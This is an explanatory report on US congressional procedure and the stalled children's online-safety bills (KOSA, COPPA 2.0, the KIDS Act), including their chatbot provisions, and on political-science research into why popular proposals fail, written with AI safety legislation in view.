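# Why popular technology safety bills stall in Congress, and what that predicts for AI safety legislation

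## How a bill becomes law in Congress, and how few do

Online-safety bills require internet platforms to reduce harm to users, most often children. Members of Congress have introduced such bills for years, and polls have found large majorities in favour of them, but few have become law. The best known, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but expired without a floor vote in the House. Members have since introduced AI safety bills, some of which would put duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Whether those bills fare better depends on why the earlier ones stalled, which people who study Congress disagree about.

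Congress has two chambers. The House has 435 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 100, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. Congress works in numbered two-year periods, each also called "a Congress". The 119th began on 3 January 2025 and ends on 3 January 2027. A bill that has not become law by the end of its Congress dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over.

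### From introduction to signature

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that many bills skip parts of the textbook sequence. A hypothetical bill can show the whole sequence. Suppose a House member wants large video apps to switch off autoplay for users under 16. Lawyers in the House's drafting office help her write the bill. She asks colleagues to cosponsor it, which means adding their names to show support, and then introduces it. A senator introduces the same text in the Senate. Members don't need anyone's approval to introduce a bill, which helps explain why they introduce so many.

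The Speaker, who leads the House majority, refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. Its progress then depends largely on the committee's chair, who is always a member of the majority party. The committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and the chair chooses which ones it considers. The chair may call a hearing, where company representatives, officials and advocates testify, but the rules do not require one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where committee members vote on changes to the text and then on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill that lacks the votes. A chair who dislikes the autoplay bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without any member having to vote on the record.

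Gatekeeping is the power of a leader or committee chair to stop a bill by never putting it to a vote. A veto point is any stage at which one actor can stop a bill. House members can get around gatekeepers with a discharge petition, a motion that forces a bill out of committee and onto the floor once 218 members have signed it. For members of the majority party, signing usually means publicly defying their own leaders.

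A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills that the House may consider. The majority party's leaders decide which bills on it reach the floor, and many never do. Most that do come up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. The alternative needs only a majority, but the Rules Committee must first write, and the House adopt, a special rule, which is a resolution that sets the debate time and the amendments allowed. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the committee generally acts for the party's leaders. So the leaders can keep the autoplay bill off the floor, and if they bring it up under suspension, a little over a third of the members voting can defeat it.

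In the Senate, a majority is seldom enough to pass a bill. The chamber can take up a bill at once if no senator objects, but a senator can place a "hold" on it by telling the majority leader that he or she will object. The leader can instead move to proceed to the bill, but senators may debate that motion without limit, as they may the bill itself and most amendments. Blocking a bill by extended debate, or by threatening it, is called a filibuster. To limit debate, 16 senators sign a motion for cloture, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate agree, normally 60 members, no more than 30 hours of consideration remain. The final vote on the bill takes a simple majority. Forty-one senators can therefore stop the autoplay bill by not voting for cloture.

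Even a bill with well over 60 supporters takes up the leader's time, possibly once to bring it up and again to finish it. The Senate sat for 1,265 hours in 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), a table in the official journal of Congress. If it had spent the full 30 hours on each bill and done nothing else, it could have finished 42. Senators usually save this time by unanimous consent, which gives each of them some leverage. Congress has passed laws exempting a few kinds of measure from the 60-vote requirement, notably certain budget bills and resolutions that cancel a recent agency rule. The National Archives' *119th Congress* list for the first session includes 72 laws, 22 of which are resolutions cancelling agency rules. A bill that puts new duties on companies fits neither exemption.

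Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise the two trade amended versions, or appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise, which each chamber must then pass. If the House wants the autoplay rule to override state laws and the Senate does not, either can let the bill die by refusing to change its position. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the agreed bill or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

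### How many bills get through

The table uses counts for each session from the Congressional Record to show how many bills survive these stages. The *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2022) and the 2023 edition cover the 117th Congress, the 2024 and 2026 editions cover the 118th, and a September 2026 *Résumé* covers the 119th through 31 August. The totals include bills and joint resolutions, the two forms that can become law. The committee column counts measures reported by a committee of the chamber where they were introduced.

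| Congress | Introduced | Reported from committee | Public laws | Laws per 100 introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 917 (6.0%) | 362 | 2.4 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 1,404 (8.5%) | 274 | 1.7 |
| 119th (2025 to date) | 15,983 | 1,050 (6.6%) | 149 | 0.9 |

The law counts are based on public law numbers. The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws, 34 in its first session and 240 in its second, according to the National Archives. The 119th had reached number 149 by 23 November 2026, according to the Archives' *Public Laws*. The 116th Congress (2019–2020) reached number 344, according to the Archives' *Final Listing for the Second Session, 116th Congress*.

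The last column is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, and is the usual starting point for a forecast. It is too low as a forecast for a serious bill, because many members introduce bills to make a point or please a constituency, and because when a House bill has a Senate twin, normally at most one of the two can become law. A bill that a committee has reported has a much better chance. If every law had first been reported by a committee, 39 percent of reported measures would have become law in the 117th Congress and 20 percent in the 118th, though not quite every law was.

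Most bills stop in committee, and many of the rest pass one chamber but not the other. In the 118th Congress, the House passed 660 of its own bills and the Senate passed 178 of those. The Senate passed 275 of its own bills and the House passed 95 of those. In the current Congress, the House had passed 666 of its own bills by the end of August 2026, and the Senate had passed only 54 of them. Passage by one chamber, whatever the margin, has therefore been poor evidence that a bill will soon become law. Many other bills never get a first vote, and 500 measures were still on the Senate's calendar when the 118th Congress ended.

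Open disagreement at the later stages is rare by comparison. The Record's tables show only one conference report since January 2021, in 2023. Presidents vetoed 15 measures between January 2021 and August 2026, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. Nine of the vetoes came in 2023, all of them on resolutions of disapproval, eight against federal agency rules and one against a District of Columbia law.

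The 118th Congress enacted about three-fifths of its laws in its last weeks, mostly after the election. It had enacted 106 by 23 October 2024, according to *Lawmaking lows* (2024), an article in the congressional newspaper Roll Call. It finished with 274. The 119th Congress has enacted 149 so far, and that total will rise.

### Laws inside other laws

Congress enacted an average of about 828 laws per two-year term in the 1950s and 355 per term in the five Congresses to 2022, Roll Call reported. But the laws grew longer. The average statute was 2.5 pages in the 80th Congress (1947–1948), according to a Brookings Institution table (2024). The average was about 16 pages in the 118th Congress and is 21 so far in the 119th. Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton, told Roll Call (2022) that "Congress is not in gridlock." Measured by pages, the 116th Congress was the most productive since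 the 80th.

A few laws fill most of the pages Congress enacts. The median law of the 119th Congress is two pages long, and many of the short ones transfer a parcel of land, rename a clinic or authorise a medal. The annual defence act and six spending acts fill 2,256 of the 3,134 pages enacted up to 23 November 2026, or 72 percent, and the defence act alone fills 1,259. In 2021 the defence act filled 910 of the 2,448 pages in the National Archives' *117th Congress* list for the first session. Congress cannot easily let these must-pass bills lapse, and members attach other measures to them. Page counts exaggerate how much unrelated policy the bills carry, since most of a defence act concerns the armed forces and most of a spending act concerns spending.

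A better measure follows the text of individual bills. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) counted both bills that pass on their own and "hitchhikers", which become law as provisions of other bills. They found that Congress is more productive and less partisan than the usual tallies suggest, and that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. Their count is probably too low because, as they noted in *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, it did not yet include bills enacted only in part, or ideas that failed in one Congress and were picked up in a later one.

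Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee in the 118th Congress, sponsored a water resources bill and the E-BRIDGE Act, which dealt with grants for rural broadband. Neither became law under its own number, but Congress included large parts of both in the Thomas R. Carper Water Resources Development Act of 2024, a 240-page law with a Senate bill number. Counting by bill number gives one Senate success and two House failures, although Graves got much of what he proposed.

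A technology bill can become law as a rider (a measure attached to an unrelated bill), so forecasters who search for its title among the public laws can miss its passage. A rider doesn't need its own floor time, but it still depends on the party leaders and the chairs of the responsible committees, who settle the final text of the must-pass bill that carries it.

### What "broadly popular" and "stall" mean

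Advocates cite three kinds of evidence that a bill is broadly popular. The first is a poll majority, in which more than half of respondents favour the bill or a short description of it. The second is many cosponsors, meaning a large share of a chamber, drawn from both parties. The third is a lopsided vote, in which at least two-thirds of those voting in one chamber vote yes, the share needed to pass a bill under suspension of the rules.

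Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found that the members of Congress who are most successful at getting laws made tend to draw more of their cosponsors from the other party, and Dobson (2025) builds on their work in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*. This correlation across members does not establish that adding cosponsors to a particular bill would help it advance, since a skilled legislator may be good at both recruiting cosponsors and getting bills through.

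A bill can meet one of these tests and fail another. In April 2013, polls put public support for extending background checks to more gun sales near 90 percent, but a Senate amendment to do so failed with 54 votes in favor and 46 against because it needed 60. Far more often, a bill passes that has no majority in polls because hardly any voter has heard of it. A land conveyance, for example, can clear both chambers without objection.

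A bill stalls when its Congress ends before both chambers have held a final vote on it, or when the chambers pass different versions and never agree on a single text. A bill has not stalled if a chamber voted it down, a veto killed it, or its substance became law as part of another bill.

There are four competing explanations for why popular bills stall. The first is that the American system favours existing policy, so a change needs far more than a bare majority at every stage. The second is that party leaders and committee chairs block votes on bills that would pass. The third, which many advocates of online-safety bills favour, is that the technology industry's lobbying stops or weakens bills that threaten its business. The fourth, from sceptics, is that public support is thin, because voters who tell pollsters they support a bill seldom push for it, and that the disputes over free speech,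 privacy and state law are real.

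## What happened to the online-safety bills

Judging these explanations requires knowing where each bill stopped and who controlled the next step. Most of the history concerns two bills. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would regulate how platforms design their products for minors, meaning users under 17. The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) would regulate what companies do with young people's personal data. It would extend a 1998 law, which covers only children under 13, to teenagers, and ban advertising targeted at individual children or teenagers.

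The Senate has passed both bills at least once, and the House passed its own versions of both in June 2026, but neither has become law. The chambers now agree on much of the content but disagree about KOSA's central provision, the duty of care.

### What the duty of care would require

A duty of care is a legal duty, enforceable by an agency or a court, to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In KOSA the duty applies to design features, the parts of a platform that increase how often or how long minors use it. *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Section by Section* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, gives nudges, filters and personalised recommendations as examples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the current Senate text would require platforms to take reasonable care, when they build and run these features, to prevent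 or reduce certain harms to minors. These harms are sexual exploitation, severe threats of violence, drug and alcohol sales, gambling, financial deception, eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, patterns of compulsive use, and some diagnosable depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use.

Suppose a video app has a feed that never ends, and the company sees in its own data that thousands of 14-year-olds are scrolling past 2 a.m. on school nights. The feed is a design feature because it increases the time minors spend on the app, and the late-night scrolling is evidence of compulsive use. The company would have to respond as a reasonable company would. The bill does not prescribe a particular fix, so the company might end the feed after 40 minutes or switch it off for minors at night. If it chose a pop-up reminder and then saw in its data that teenagers ignored it,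 it would probably have to try something stronger.

If the company did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could sue, but it would have to persuade a court that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Proof that one teenager had lost sleep or become depressed would not be enough, because the duty covers only the company's conduct. The company could defend itself by showing which measures it had tested and why it had rejected others.

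An open standard like this can cover features that nobody has invented yet, but a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. In The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed KOSA for five years without taking a position on it, asked who would decide what is reasonable and noted that the answer could change from one administration to the next. Civil liberties groups add that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful speech.

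### Through the Senate but not the House, 2022–2024

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced COPPA 2.0 in 2021. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced KOSA in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills in July 2022, but the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, did not bring them to the Senate floor, and they expired with the 117th Congress in January 2023.

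The committee approved the bills again on 27 July 2023. Axios' *Senate Commerce Committee advances KOSA and COPPA* (2023) noted that Schumer would need to make room for them in a limited floor schedule. Several members also wanted changes before a floor vote, mainly because LGBTQ groups feared that KOSA would harm online communities that young people relied on. The bills then waited a year, during which the sponsors narrowed KOSA so that only the FTC, and not state attorneys general, could enforce its duty of care. Schumer brought the two bills up as a single package, the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, and the Senate passed it 91–3 on 30 July 2024.

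The House never voted on the Senate's package. Its Energy and Commerce Committee was working on its own versions, and the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had cancelled a markup scheduled for June. The committee approved both bills in September, but they stalled a second time when House leaders did not schedule a floor vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said in December 2024 that the duty of care might allow violations of free speech. Both bills expired on 3 January 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), notes that both bills have cleared the Senate and this House committee without reaching the president.

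COPPA 2.0 has no duty of care, but it was part of the same Senate package and expired with it, so its failure in 2024 is weak evidence of how much opposition the bill itself faced.

### Two competing versions, 2025–2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA on 14 May 2025 as S. 1748 (U.S. Senate, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2025). The bill then stalled for a third time, spending almost 15 months in the Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. By August 2026 it had 75 cosponsors, counting its lead sponsors, 15 more than the 60 votes cloture requires.

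House Republicans wrote their own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). On 11 December 2025, Gus Bilirakis of Florida offered the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), which kept the bill's name but replaced the duty of care with a section called "Preventing harm to minors." The Energy and Commerce Committee advanced 18 children's online-safety bills that month, according to Crowell & Moring. The Washington Times (2026) counted at least three House Republican rewrites of KOSA in two years, made partly to satisfy the party's own members and partly to prepare the bill for legal challenges.

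On 3 March 2026 the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, introduced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), which combined KOSA with other bills. The committee approved it two days later along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). The bill omitted the duty of care and said that nothing in the relevant section created one. At about the same time, the Senate unanimously passed COPPA 2.0 as a separate bill, according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. The House did not vote on that bill.

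A party-line bill could not have won the two-thirds needed under suspension of the rules. On 22 June Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a revised text that both supported. According to Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, the March text would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, whereas the June text left stronger state laws in place. The negotiators also made it harder for a platform to avoid its obligations by claiming not to know a user's age. They added a version of COPPA 2.0 and required data brokers holding minors' data to register with the FTC, but they did not restore the duty of care.

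Guthrie moved to suspend the rules and pass the bill on 29 June, one week after the deal. The House passed it 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority that suspension requires.

Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected it the same day, writing in the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) that they would not "greenlight hollow reforms". Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate". The fourth stall began when the bill reached the Senate. Majority Leader John Thune decides whether to bring it to the floor, and Blackburn and Blumenthal, the two senators most associated with the issue, oppose it.

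The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 1748 on 5 August. News outlets, including Broadband Breakfast in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026), described the vote as unanimous. The committee's own account, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026), lists it as a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Support on the committee was broad but came with reservations. Markey, a committee member, said afterwards in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that he feared officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ young people. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment on mental health advertising because committee leaders wanted to send out a clean bill.

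### The House and Senate texts compared

The table compares the KIDS Act as the House passed it with KOSA as the Senate committee amended it. Most of the details come from the KOSA report cited above and the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

| | House: KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Senate: KOSA (S. 1748) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | None, with a clause disclaiming one | Reasonable care in the design of features |
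| Harms to address | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, alcohol and gambling, financial deception | The same, plus eating and substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, some depression and anxiety, compulsive use |
| Platforms | Mainly social media, with separate rules for online games | Social media, online games, messaging apps, video streaming |
| Knowledge that a user is a minor | Platform knew or should have known | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply |
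| State law | Overrides only conflicting laws; stronger protections survive | Stronger protections also survive |
| Age verification | Not required of social media; required of pornography sites | Not required; a separate bill covers pornography sites |
| AI chatbots | Disclosures, crisis information and break reminders for minors | Separate bills |
| Enforcement | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC; in the 2024 text, state attorneys general could enforce everything except the duty of care |

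**Duty of care.** The House text would replace the duty with a requirement that platforms "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on the listed harms. The word "reasonable" leaves some room for argument here too, but the requirement does not cover compulsive use or any mental health condition, and the bill disclaims a duty of care.

The House bill would still affect endless scroll. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) names "infinite scrolling or auto play" as a design feature. The video app would have to give users it knew were minors a control that limits features encouraging compulsive use, set by default to the most protective level, and a way to limit their time on the app. A 14-year-old could turn the control off. The company could not nudge her to do so, but if she did and kept scrolling at 2 a.m., it would still have met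 its obligation. The Senate bill would also require protective defaults, and the company would have to keep checking whether they were enough.

The House text would require an annual independent audit of each platform, and the platform would have to publish the average time known minors spent on it. Parents and regulators might learn from the audit that the control was not working, but the bill would not require the company to redesign the feed.

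Almost all the requirements apply only to users whom the platform knows to be minors, so the definition of "know" determines how many teenagers the bills protect. The March text applied them only if a company actually knew a user was a minor or willfully disregarded the facts. If a user entered a false birth year but posted every week about her eighth-grade homework, a company that had simply not looked at her posts would probably have escaped liability. Under the "should have known" standard adopted in June, the FTC could argue that a reasonably diligent company would have noticed. The Senate bill's wording is different but probably has a similar effect, and the bill would direct the FTC to publish guidance on its standard. The House package keeps the willful-disregard standard in its limits on market research about minors and its rules for data brokers.

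**State law.** The House and Senate disagreed until June over preemption, the displacing of state law by federal law. The KIDS Act would now override a state law only when the two conflict. For example, it would probably displace a state law that forbids gaming platforms to limit users' financial transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state could still give parents more control than the federal bill does. The bill also preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, but some critics still fear it would make it harder to sue companies over design features, according to reporting that Bernard cites.

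**Age verification.** Both versions of KOSA include a clause stating that they do not require platforms to verify ages, but the clause may have less effect in practice than it appears to. A company that faces penalties for failing to recognise a minor has a reason to check users' ages, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some operators might do so to be sure of complying. The Record goes further, treating highly effective age checks as a consequence of the duty of care. The House package requires age checks only in its SCREEN Act provisions, which cover sites where more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors. The Senate committee voted 15 to 13 along party lines for a similar bill on 5 August, but it has to vote again because too few members attended in person.

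The KIDS Act is also one of the few bills regulating AI products to have passed either chamber. Its chatbot provisions would apply when a provider knows or should know that a user is under 17. The chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system at the start of the first conversation and whenever the user asks, give crisis hotline information if the user raises suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. The provider would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. These requirements are specific enough for a company to check its own compliance, but they do not cover how developers train or test their models.

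The Senate has put chatbot rules in separate bills, which the Commerce Committee approved on the same day as KOSA. The CHATBOT Act would require companies to get parental consent before a minor opens an account and to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep a child's conversations in memory. The committee removed a provision that would have let individuals sue under that act, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC.

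Under the House bill, the FTC could ask a court for civil penalties and injunctions. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents for damages or an injunction, but only after notifying the FTC, and not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company. The bill would not give individuals a new right to sue, but families could still sue under state tort law.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

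Press reports show no Senate vote on the KIDS Act or S. 1748 as of 5 December 2026. Both chambers have passed a version of COPPA 2.0 in this Congress, but the House passed its version only as part of the KIDS Act, and the chambers have not agreed on a single text.

The Senate could pass S. 1748 and send it to the House, where leaders would have to accept the duty of care or negotiate. Senate passage would mark the first time both chambers had passed a version of KOSA in the same Congress. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the duty of care and told The Record in August that senators were unlikely to let the bill through on a voice vote. Thune might prefer not to spend floor time on cloture. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, was more optimistic. He said the chambers had already settled preemption and the knowledge standard, both of which had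 looked difficult a year earlier.

Some negotiators have tried to settle the dispute by tying online-safety bills to AI legislation. In June Blackburn was working with the White House on a package, and a supporter quoted in Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) said the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care". The package would have combined KOSA with the App Store Accountability Act, on age checks in app stores, and the NO FAKES Act, on digital imitations of people. In exchange, Congress would have limited state regulation of AI, one of the technology industry's main requests, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. The House compromise may have had a similar purpose. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that its negotiators expected White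 House support, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation". No such trade has become law.

The annual defence bill is the remaining must-pass bill to which senators have discussed attaching online-safety measures. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a November package of amendments to the Senate's version included a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin. Their bill would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. KOSA was not among the measures Mollenkamp described. Advocates were also still asking the House to take up a Senate-passed bill on sexually explicit deepfakes, which had awaited a House vote since January.

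The KIDS Act, S. 1748 and the Senate's COPPA 2.0 all expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

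## The view that the system favours existing policy

Some political scientists point out that most proposals to change federal policy fail, including most of those the public supports, because opponents can stop a proposal by winning at any one veto point. They attribute this to status-quo bias, the tendency of a political system to keep existing policy even when a change has more support. If they are right, this bias could explain why an online-safety bill like KOSA stalled, even without hostile party leaders or technology lobbyists.

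### How often popular proposals become policy

The main evidence is a count that Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and his assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, such as a fence along the whole Mexican border, a line-item veto for the president or a cut in Medicare spending. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years of the survey. They dropped 84 proposals that the government had adopted only in part, which left 1,779.

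The government made 588 of those changes, or 33 percent. It made about 30 percent of the changes that a narrow majority of the public favoured, and only about 43 percent of those that 80 percent of the public favoured.

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) sorted the same proposals by whether most middle-income people and most affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile) favoured them. The table combines the paper's counts with adoption rates from the full dataset. The 39 percent in the top row is estimated from the dataset's totals.

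| Who favoured the change | Proposals | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities of both groups | 978 | about 39% |
| Only the affluent majority | 107 | 37% |
| Only the middle-income majority | 78 | 26% |
| Neither | 616 | 23% |

Public support clearly helps, since a proposal that both groups favoured was about 1.7 times as likely to become policy as one that both opposed. But majorities were much better at preventing change than at getting it. Both groups got their way 77 percent of the time when they opposed a change and 39 percent of the time when they wanted one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which interest groups lobbied in Washington and also found that existing policy usually survived.

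For a serious and popular bill, these rates are a better starting point than the one or two percent of introduced measures that become law. They exclude the many bills that nobody expects to pass, and a proposal counts as adopted whichever bill carried it. Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced KOSA in February 2022, so by Gilens's four-year test it had failed by February 2026. Most proposals with 80 percent support also failed that test, so KOSA's failure is weak evidence of anything unusual.

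The rates also have limits as a forecast. Pollsters mostly ask about contested proposals, so the dataset leaves out changes that pass without controversy. Some policies are the subject of several questions, including at least nine on the North American Free Trade Agreement, so there are fewer than 1,779 independent cases. The surveys also stop in 2002, and Congress has enacted fewer laws per term since then. Leaving out the 84 partial adoptions matters little, because counting them all as successes would raise the overall rate only from 33 to 36 percent.

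### Whose support matters

Gilens and Page cared less about how often change happens than about whose support brings it about. They estimated a model with three predictors: support among people at the middle of the income distribution, support among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as a stand-in for economic elites, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They combined the groups' positions into one number:

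alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for groups opposed. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on a side adds less than the one before. If no group favours a proposal, alignment is −0.69 when one group strongly opposes it and −1.79 when five do.

The model's predicted probability of adoption was 0.16 when five groups strongly opposed a change and none favoured it, and 0.47 when five strongly favoured it and none opposed it. An increase in support among the affluent from 20 to 80 percent raised the probability by a similar amount, from about 0.18 to 0.45. Middle-income support had almost no effect once the model included the other two predictors. Its coefficient was 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have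 little or no independent influence on policy.

The model's three predictors together explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes (an R-squared of .074). R-squared tends to be low when the outcome is yes or no, so the figure understates the model's strength, but a forecaster who knew all three predictors would still often be wrong. The model also leaves out which party controlled Congress and what its leaders wanted. Grossmann and Isaac (2022), in *Political Parties and Interest Groups in Unequal Public Influence on Policy Adoption*, reanalysed the proposals and added the positions of each party's leaders.

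Critics concentrated on the finding about average citizens. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes policy follows. The two groups' levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, and their majorities agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, Branham and colleagues found that the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting changes adopted, succeeding 37 percent of the time against 26 percent for the middle. In 125 of the 185 cases, the proposed change was not adopted.

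Omar Bashir had reached the same 53-to-47 split in 2015. He also tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent. He reported that the method would wrongly put the citizens' coefficient near zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets but kept only the 5 percent or so whose simpler correlations resembled the real data, and that these were mostly datasets in which citizens happened to appear to have little influence. When Gilens reran the simulation without that filter, and without a step that had shrunk the coefficients, the near-zero result appeared in under 1 percent of trials. This was a good answer to the simulation, but it did not affect Bashir's count of who won.

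The political scientist Peter Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income people do about as well as the affluent because even a government that listened only to the affluent would usually adopt what the middle wanted. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he and Page had already made this point, and that benefiting from other people's influence is different from having your own. He also calculated that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, pointed out that this calculation used only 5.1 percent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

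Gilens and Page answered their critics in a May 2016 article listed on Good Authority, a political science site. They wrote that none of the criticisms, alone or combined, undermined their central claims.

Enns made a stronger objection ten years later. In a 2012 book, Gilens looked only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found that policy followed the affluent and ignored everyone else. Enns (2026) showed in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that selecting proposals this way can produce that result by itself.

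Proposals that poor people like much more than the affluent do are bound to have fairly high support among the poor, but they pass less often than average. Proposals that the poor like much less tend to have low support among the poor, but they pass more often. Within each set, a proposal with more support from the poor is more likely to pass. When a researcher combines the sets, the difference in their passage rates cancels this trend, and support from the poor seems not to matter. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

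To check, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method gave a median estimate of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 from the real data. Enns did not conclude that the two groups are equally influential. When he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the corrected method still made the poor look influential, because the groups' preferences are so similar. He also found that the other analysis, which includes all the predictors together, depends heavily on an assumption about survey error that nobody can verify.

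Enns then treated the public as a single group. With each predictor on a scale from 0 to 1, public support had a coefficient of 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-membership groups 1.11. The difference between the public and business was within the margin of error. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, since richer people still seem to have more influence. Enns replied that many readers had taken the claim of no influence literally, and that the data cannot support it.

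Enns makes the stronger argument about the median voter, which means that majority support in polls gives online-safety bills a modest advantage. That advantage doesn't make them likely to pass. Both sides use the same record of which proposals the government adopted, and most of the popular proposals in it failed.

State policy also often differs from public opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies, covering issues such as abortion, health care and law enforcement. States were more likely to have a policy when more residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Matches were more common on issues that got more attention. Some mismatches were policies that most residents opposed, so not all were failures to act. Still, most state legislatures can end debate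 with a simple majority, which suggests that the US Senate's 60-vote rule is at most part of the reason popular proposals fail.

### Why a majority can lose

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains how supermajority rules can block change even when leaders allow a vote and no lobbyists are involved. He places policies and legislators on a line and assumes each legislator votes for the option closer to their own position.

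A hypothetical chamber has seven legislators, numbered 1 to 7 by how strictly they want to regulate platforms. Legislator 1 wants no rules and legislator 7 wants the strictest ones. Under simple majority rule, policy would tend to end up at the position of legislator 4, the median. But ending debate takes a three-fifths majority, which here means five votes.

| Existing policy | Proposal | Legislators in favour | Result |
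|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Passes |
| 2.2 | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails |
| 2.2 | 3.7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Passes |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails |
| 3.5 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Fails |

Any move towards stricter rules needs the vote of legislator 3, the fifth vote counting down from 7. Any move towards looser rules needs legislator 5. If existing policy lies anywhere from 3 to 5, no change can pass, because legislator 3 opposes making it stricter and legislator 5 opposes making it looser. These two legislators are called the pivots. When policy is at 3.5, for example, legislators 4 to 7 want stricter rules but cannot pass them, even though they are a majority.

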